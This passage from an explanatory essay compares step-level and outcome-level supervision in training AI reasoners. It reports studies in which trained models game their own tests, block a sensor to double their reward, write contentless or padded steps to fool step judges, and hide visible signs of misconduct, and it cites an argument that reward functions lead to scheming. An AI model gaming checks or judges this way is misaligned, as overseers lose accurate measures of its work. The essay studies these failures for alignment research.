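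More judgments also mean more opportunities for error. If a judge wrongly rejects one sound step in 100, and the errors are independent, the judge will accept every step of a sound 10-step solution about 90% of the time, but every step of a sound 60-step solution only about 55% of the time. Shorter steps therefore need to be easier to judge accurately, or the judge will penalize many good solutions.

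### What more judging could settle

Philosophers of science have also asked whether more effort would break the remaining ties between theories that fit the same evidence. Around the start of the 20th century, the French physicist Pierre Duhem considered experiments meant to decide whether light was a stream of particles or a wave. He argued that even if an experiment refuted the particle theory, it would not prove the wave theory, because light might be something nobody had yet imagined. The American philosopher W. V. O. Quine later extended the problem of underdetermination from physics to all knowledge.

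The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Underdetermination of Scientific Theory* distinguishes transient underdetermination, by the evidence available so far, from permanent underdetermination, by all possible evidence. In one of its examples, a shopper spends $10 on apples at $1 each and oranges at $2 each. The total is compatible with one orange and eight apples, two oranges and six apples, and several other combinations. Rechecking the total would leave the choice between them permanently open, but learning that the shopper bought nine pieces of fruit would settle it, because only one orange and eight apples would fit.

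Some of the ties under step supervision are temporary. A more careful judge can catch many persuasive but wrong steps, and new problems can separate methods that happened to produce the same lines on the old ones. Judging a system in new situations can also separate some aims, as moving the coin did in CoinRun. But more judgments of the same kind will not rule out an aim that leads to acceptable steps in every situation the trainers can create. Nor will they rule out a computation that always produces the same text as another, or text that has no effect on the answer.

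A different kind of evidence might still settle them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes an argument by the philosophers Larry Laudan and Jarrett Leplin that new instruments can distinguish theories that no earlier observation could. In AI, changing a written step to see whether the answer changes is a simple instrument of this kind. Interpretability research, which tries to read the computation inside a network, could become a much more powerful one. Byrnes would rather intervene directly on what a system wants, and thinks process supervision makes neither of the two approaches he favours any easier. In *“Behaviorist” RL reward functions lead to scheming*, Byrnes (2025) argued that almost every reward function in the literature would eventually lead to a system that pretends to be docile while looking for chances to misbehave. He thinks this applies to future language models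 too, if their abilities come overwhelmingly from reinforcement learning.

Transient ties may also keep returning. The philosopher P. Kyle Stanford argued that scientists have good reason to doubt current theories even without permanently tied rivals, provided that there is always some equally well-confirmed alternative that nobody has thought of. The evidence that supported Aristotle's mechanics also supported later theories that his followers had not conceived. Similarly, in the diamond vault, each improvement to the data excludes one bad reporter and leaves room for another. Designers who add a check for every unendorsed method they know of should therefore not assume that the list is complete. They are also worse off than scientists in one respect, because a scientist faced with two equally good theories can suspend judgment, while a training run always ends with a particular policy.

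Laudan also distinguished the claim that at least one alternative fits the evidence from the claim that all the alternatives fit it equally well. The strong version of the parity objection is mistaken because the existence of several policies with perfect step scores establishes only the first, weaker claim. That is enough to refute the view that step rewards fix the method, especially if "method" means the aim or the internal computation. But it does not show that step rewards leave as much open as outcome rewards, or that what they leave open is equally dangerous.

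Byrnes's position is compatible with this comparison. Karnofsky had suggested that misleading substitutes for the intended goal might be less of a problem under process supervision. Byrnes thought this possible, but said he would describe it as "however bad process-based supervision is, outcome-based supervision is even worse". Premise 4 needs only a comparison of that kind, though the comparison won't hold everywhere. If the answer key is reliable and the judge of steps is easy to fool, training on steps alone could produce worse methods than training on results.

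## Training on steps compared with training on results

To test premise 4 directly, researchers would train two copies of the same model, one on judgments of its steps and the other on its results, and compare how the copies reach their answers. Few experiments come close to this, and the two best-known early comparisons each tested something slightly different.

### Two early comparisons

Uesato and colleagues compared the two methods in 2022 on GSM8K, a collection of grade-school math word problems, using a language model with 70 billion parameters. For outcome supervision, they showed the model five worked examples and had it write 96 solutions to each training problem. They kept the solutions with the right answer, trained the model to imitate them, and repeated the cycle. For process supervision, they trained the model to imitate solutions that people had written. On each test problem,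 each model wrote 96 solutions and gave its most common answer.

They also trained two judges to pick the best of the 96 solutions. They trained the outcome judge to predict, after every step, whether the final answer would be right, and used human labels to train the step judge to predict whether the steps so far were correct.

| Training of the solver | How it chose a solution | Wrong final answers | Right answers with a faulty step |
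|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome | Most common answer | 23.5% | 19.8% |
| Process | Most common answer | 22.3% | 11.4% |
| Outcome | Outcome judge | 16.6% | 12.4% |
| Process | Outcome judge | 14.8% | 4.4% |
| Process | Step judge | 14.1% | 3.5% |

The two kinds of training led to similar rates of wrong final answers, but the outcome-trained solver reached more of its right answers through faulty steps. Without a judge, the outcome-trained solver would answer about 765 of 1,000 problems correctly, 151 of them through faulty steps, and the process-trained solver would answer 777 correctly, 89 of them through faulty steps.

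The size of this gap is uncertain because the annotators checked only 200 right answers per model and often disagreed. The outcome-trained solver does worse whether we count only the solutions that both annotators faulted or also those that just one did. Without a judge, its rate is 7.9% by the first standard, compared with 4.8% for the other solver. By the second, the rates are 31.7% and 18.0%.

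Some of the gap may come from what the model learned from human solutions rather than from harm done by outcome rewards. When Uesato and colleagues applied outcome training to a model that had already learned to imitate human solutions, its final-answer error fell from 22.3% to 20.2%, while its rate of faulty steps barely changed, from 11.4% to 12.1%. Models thus made far fewer faulty steps after outcome training if they had first learned to write sound ones, as premise 3 would lead us to expect.

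The outcome judge was also fairly good at judging steps. Its verdicts matched the human step labels on 85% of steps, but matched the final-answer labels used to train it on only 77%. Uesato and colleagues suspect that it was easier to recognise a correct step than to work out the answer. When they trained the five-example model on this judge's scores instead of the answer key, its rate of faulty steps fell from 12.4% to 5.5%, even though the training used no step labels. They warn that this may not happen outside mathematics, because a faulty step in mathematics usually leads to a wrong answer. They expect a larger difference between the two kinds of supervision in fields where bad behaviour, such as manipulating a user, can improve the rating of the result.

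In 2023, Lightman and colleagues compared judges on harder problems. A single model built on GPT-4 wrote all the solutions, and each judge picked the one it rated highest. The outcome judge was trained on 100 solutions per problem, labelled by their final answers. The step judge was trained on 800,000 human labels on the steps of 75,000 solutions. It scored a solution by multiplying the probabilities it gave to each step being correct, so a single doubtful step could lower the score sharply. Ten steps at 0.95 give a score of about 0.60, while nine steps at 0.99 and one at 0.30 give about 0.27.

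The step judge picked a solution with the right answer for 78.2% of 500 problems from MATH. On 234 questions from recent science and mathematics exams, it did so for 72.9%, compared with 63.8% for the outcome judge and 61.3% for a majority vote among the solutions. On the calculus questions, the outcome judge's 68.9% was lower than the majority vote's 80.0%.

These two judges had learned from very different data, so Lightman and colleagues also ran a smaller, controlled comparison. They used the large step judge instead of people to label one set of solutions in different ways, then trained small judges on each kind of label. Labels that located the first mistake worked best. Labels that gave only the large judge's verdict on the whole solution came next, and labels from the answer key came last. The answer key therefore did worse both because it did not locate mistakes and because it accepted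 solutions that reached the right answer by wrong reasoning.

This is strong evidence that step labels produce better judges of mathematics, but it bears only indirectly on premise 4. Lightman and colleagues deliberately did not train a solver on the judgments. They also graded the chosen solutions by their final answers, so the scores do not show how many had sound reasoning. OpenAI's *Improving mathematical reasoning with process supervision* adds that nobody knew how far the results would apply to other subjects. Later experiments did reward solvers for their reasoning. As described earlier, both the rubric training and the added rewards for used and checkable reasoning improved the written work.

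### Are results harder to learn from?

Defenders of process supervision also argue that it makes learning easier, since a single reward at the end doesn't show which steps deserve the credit. Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025) proved in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* that the disadvantage of rewarding only results can be smaller than this argument suggests.

Their learner has a set of complete runs and knows only the total reward of each. It looks for the step rewards that best explain the totals. Suppose a run has two steps, the first either A or B and the second either C or D. The data contain three combinations:

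- A then C earns 1.0.
- A then D earns 0.6.
- B then C earns 0.7.

Replacing C with D lowers the reward by 0.4, and replacing A with B lowers it by 0.3. The learner can infer that B then D would earn 0.3, although no run has included that sequence, and that A then C is best. It can't determine how much of the 1.0 reward comes from A and how much from C, but it can choose well without this information.

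The theorem bounds the error when the learner uses its estimated step rewards to predict how much a policy π will earn on average. With probability at least 1 − δ, the error is at most a constant times

H^(3/2) × √(C × log(N/δ) / n).

Here H is the number of steps in a run, n is the number of runs and N is the number of candidate reward functions. C measures how well the data cover the policy π, as the largest factor by which π is more likely than the policy that collected the data to reach a particular state and take a particular action there. If runs become twice as long, the learner needs eight times as many to keep the same bound. Jia and colleagues conclude that, apart from polynomial factors like this one, learning from outcomes is statistically no harder than learning from steps.

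The data need to cover only individual steps, as in the example, where no run combined B with D. Suppose a run consists of ten choices, each between two options, and the data come from tossing a coin for each one. Then C is only 2 for any fixed sequence of choices, even though that sequence comes up in one run in 1,024.

The guarantee is much less useful for language models' written reasoning if the state includes all the text so far, as it does in Uesato and colleagues' setup. The state before the last step then already contains almost the whole solution, so covering every step requires covering whole solutions, and C can be enormous. Learning from step rewards needs the same coverage, so a large C doesn't restore the advantage of step rewards.

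The theorem also assumes that the data already exist. A follow-up on learners that must explore for themselves, *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Jia and colleagues, 2025), presents an algorithm that learns efficiently from outcomes under certain conditions. It also describes a problem with only two steps and a reward function with d unknown parameters. The number of attempts needed to learn this problem grows exponentially with d if the learner sees only total rewards, but roughly with d² if it gets a reward after each step. Step rewards can therefore make a big difference to reachability, as they did for the combination lock.

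None of this refutes premise 1. Jia and colleagues assume that the outcome reward R is the sum of the correct step rewards:

R = r(s₁, a₁) + r(s₂, a₂) + … + r(s_H, a_H).

In the earlier example, a pupil simplifies 16/64 by striking out the 6s. Suppose the correct reward is 1 for a valid simplification and 0 for an invalid one. Under the theorem's assumption, this pupil receives a total of 0 and a pupil who divides receives 1, so a learner can tell from the totals alone that dividing is better. An answer key gives both pupils 1, because both answer 1/4. The theorem applies when a fault in the method lowers the total, whereas premise 1 is about final rewards that the fault doesn't affect.

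An answer key would satisfy the assumption if we set every step reward to zero except the last, which would be 1 for a right answer. The theorem would then apply, but the step rewards would no longer distinguish striking out from dividing. Learning from steps would be about as easy as learning from results because neither would contain any information about the method.

The advantage of a step is how much it changes the reward that a given policy can expect by the end. In the same paper, Jia and colleagues proved that a learner can use the advantages of any policy as step rewards and still find a policy that earns the most by the original standard. This supports the popular practice of scoring steps without human labels by estimating from results how much each step helps. But if the original standard is an answer key, such scores measure only whether a step leads to right answers, so they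 give no reason to prefer an endorsed method to an unsound one that always works.

### Which steps each reward reinforces

*MONA*, which Farquhar and colleagues at Google DeepMind published in January 2025, comes closer to directly testing how step rewards affect a trained system. Its experiments kept the rewards the same and changed only which actions each reward could reinforce.

In ordinary reinforcement learning, the best action a in state sᵢ is the one that maximises

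r(sᵢ, a) + E[γr(sᵢ₊₁, aᵢ₊₁) + γ²r(sᵢ₊₂, aᵢ₊₂) + …],

where γ is the discount on later rewards. An action can therefore gain credit for anything that happens afterwards. Under MONA, the best action maximises

rᴵ(sᵢ, a) + rᴬ(sᵢ, a).

As described earlier, these are the immediate reward and the overseer's approval. Rewards for later actions don't appear.

A theorem in the paper describes how this changes the agent's incentives, using a diagram in which arrows run from each thing to whatever it affects. An agent has an incentive to control something if a path of arrows leads from its action, through that thing, to a reward that counts for the action. Under ordinary reinforcement learning, each state affects the next and every later reward counts, so the agent has an incentive to control all later states and rewards. Under MONA, it has an incentive to control only the immediate reward, the approval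 and the state its action directly affects. It can still gain by misleading the overseer about the current action, but not by acting now to bring about a later reward.

The main experiment had two steps. A language model, Gemini 1.5 Flash, first read a programming problem and wrote ten tests for a solution. It then wrote a program and earned a reward for the share of its own tests that the program passed. Another language model had already scored the tests on whether each one was valid and correct, but not on whether they covered the problem well. This score counted a tenth as much as the program's reward.

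One of the problems was to decide whether a triangle is isosceles. An agent could write ten tests that all used isosceles triangles. Every test would be correct, but a program that always answered "True" would pass them all. Suppose a varied set of tests leads to a genuine solution that passes 80% of them. The total reward is then 0.1 for the tests plus 0.8 for the program, or 0.9, while the one-sided tests earn 0.1 + 1 = 1.1. Ordinary reinforcement learning credits the test-writing step with the total, so it favours the one-sided tests. MONA credits that step with only 0.1 in either case.

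Farquhar and colleagues trained ten agents with each method, using different random seeds. Ordinary reinforcement learning produced agents that wrote overly simple tests and then programs to fit them. These agents earned more of the measured reward than the MONA agents, but their programs did badly on high-quality tests that the researchers had held back, while the MONA agents' programs did much better. Agents of both kinds tried the two-step trick during training, but only ordinary reinforcement learning reinforced it.

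The agents that learned the trick received a reward for each step, and a judge had scored their tests. So judging each step was not enough to prevent an unwanted plan while the reward for the program could also reinforce the tests. This supports the earlier example in which a misleading first step raised the later scores. Premise 4 is more plausible if it covers which steps each reward reinforces as well as what the judge sees.

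MONA's success in this experiment also depended on the starting model. The test score ignored coverage, so training did little to favour varied tests over one-sided ones. The MONA agents presumably wrote varied tests because the starting model tended to, which is the kind of dependence that premise 3 describes. The researchers had also altered the model's starting behaviour by telling it that it was a "bad programmer", which left room for improvement. They believe this prompt affected the agents' exploration and learning in subtle ways.

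A second experiment used a simple grid in which an agent is meant to push one block into a hole. A camera ends the run when it detects a block going in, but the agent can place another block in front of the camera and score twice. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* reports that, in the released data, the agent did this in 91.5% of runs under ordinary reinforcement learning and in none under MONA with an ideal judge.

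Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that MONA does not correct faults within a single step, and that removing an incentive does not guarantee what a model will aim for. If developers have given a model a particular character by other means, it may still carry out plans that its reinforcement learning never encouraged. An agent could also stumble on a harmful long-term plan whose first step happens to earn a high reward, though the researchers consider this much less dangerous than training that searches for such plans.

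MONA can lose capability by ruling out good plans that people can't understand, and how much it loses depends on the overseer. The paper proves that MONA finds the best possible policy if the approval reflects perfect foresight. If the approval reflects how well an expert would do from each point onwards, the policy does at least as well as the expert. Farquhar and colleagues did not recommend MONA for the systems of early 2025, whose misbehaviour they thought developers could still detect and correct.

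### When training works against the judge

Both MONA and ordinary process supervision need a judge, and training gives a solver many chances to find the judge's weaknesses. In *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the Chinese company DeepSeek gave three reasons for abandoning learned step judges in the model it released that January. First, steps are hard to define in general reasoning. Second, it is hard to tell whether a step is correct, because automatic labels may be poor and human labels are too expensive at scale. Third, using a learned judge to supply the reward "inevitably" leads to reward hacking, and retraining the judge takes extra computing power and complicates the process.

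DeepSeek trained R1-Zero, an early version of R1, using rules that checked its answers and format, and its accuracy on the 2024 AIME rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. On reasoning tasks, the company avoided learned reward models for both steps and results because it worried that the solver would learn to exploit them. It still found that reward models for steps were good at ranking finished answers. Lightman and colleagues had tested this use, in which the solver does not adapt to the reward model.

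Outcome rewards did not determine which language R1-Zero reasoned in, and it sometimes mixed English and Chinese. To correct this in R1, DeepSeek added a reward for the share of words in the intended language, which made the reasoning easier to read but slightly reduced performance. Although this reward applied to the visible reasoning, a simple rule could compute it.

By November 2025 the company had returned to using models trained to judge reasoning. In *DeepSeekMath-V2*, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) pointed out that many proofs have no final answer to check. They trained a verifier to read a whole proof, list its faults and give it a score of 0, 0.5 or 1. The verifier earned a higher reward when its score was closer to a human expert's score.

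Premise 1 also applied to the verifier's own training. When assessing a flawed proof, the verifier could earn full reward by giving the correct score while inventing faults. Shao and colleagues therefore trained a second judge to check whether the listed faults were real and justified the score, and made its rating part of the verifier's reward. This raised the average rating of the verifier's analyses from 0.85 to 0.96, while its scores for proofs remained equally accurate. Rewarding accurate scores had not been enough to ensure good justifications. The same judge supplied both the ratings and part of the reward, so the ratings may overstate the improvement.

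The researchers used the verifier's scores to train a model that writes proofs, and kept improving the verifier on new proofs that were hard for it to score. Human experts judged that the final model's best work solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad and earned 118 of 120 points on the 2024 Putnam competition. A learned verifier can therefore support very successful training, at least when developers keep improving it. But the verifier scores complete proofs, so this is evidence for judging reasoning rather than for rewarding each step separately.

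Other studies show that training can go wrong when the judge stays fixed. In *Reward Under Attack*, Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026) trained a Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters on problems from the 2024 AIME, using a step judge's scores as the only reward. With a judge called Skywork, the average score rose from about 0.1 to over 0.8, but the model never answered more than 4% of the problems correctly.

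To find out what had earned the higher scores, they reworded the trained model's solutions to new problems without changing the mathematics. The average score fell from 0.641 to 0.472, compared with 0.246 for the untrained model. So 0.169 of the 0.395 gain from training (43%) depended on wording. Yet when they reworded ordinary solutions, the scores from a larger version of the judge hardly changed. A judge's scores may therefore seem not to depend on style until a solver trains against that judge.

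With a step judge from the Qwen family, the score reached the maximum within 100 updates and accuracy dropped to zero. The model had learned to write only "Alright, let's solve this problem step by step." The sentence contains no mistake, so a judge that looks for mistakes gives it no penalty. Both results come from an extreme test, since the problems were far too hard for such a small model and no answer check limited the hacking. But they confirm that persuasive steps, one of the four problems behind the parity objection, can arise in ordinary training without anyone trying to fool the judge.

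The way trainers combine step scores can create further loopholes. *Stop Summation* (2025) found that adding the scores together taught a model to write thinking steps without solving the problem. If every step scores 0.9, five steps that solve the problem earn 4.5, but 20 steps of general remarks earn 18. The paper proposes giving credit according to the worst remaining step, so adding steps brings no benefit. But Tiwari and colleagues also used the lowest step score with the Qwen judge, and the single empty sentence got full marks.

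A solver may even stop dividing its solution into steps. In *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026), training with step judges led some models to produce empty or nonsensical responses. With a different judge these disappeared, but the model learned to put its entire solution into one long step, so the judge scored the whole solution at once. This is what one would expect from the parity objection if nobody fixes the length of a step, and it also supports DeepSeek's concern about defining steps.

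Rewarding a model for how its visible reasoning looks to a judge can also remove the signs of misconduct without removing the misconduct, and better scoring rules may not fix this.

Combining the two kinds of reward does not automatically solve these problems either. In *When Fine-Grained Credit Assignment Helps and Hurts*, an October 2026 study of agents that edit videos, adding a process reward with a fixed weight gave worse results than outcome rewards alone on every type of task but one. After about 30 updates, the process reward kept rising while the outcome reward fell. The agents kept calling tools to gather evidence but often stopped before committing to a final result.

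The researchers reduced the problem by fading out the process reward between updates 20 and 30. The agent gets this reward early, when it can help the agent find a good method, and loses it before having much time to exploit it. After update 30, training rewards only outcomes, which leaves the method open again.
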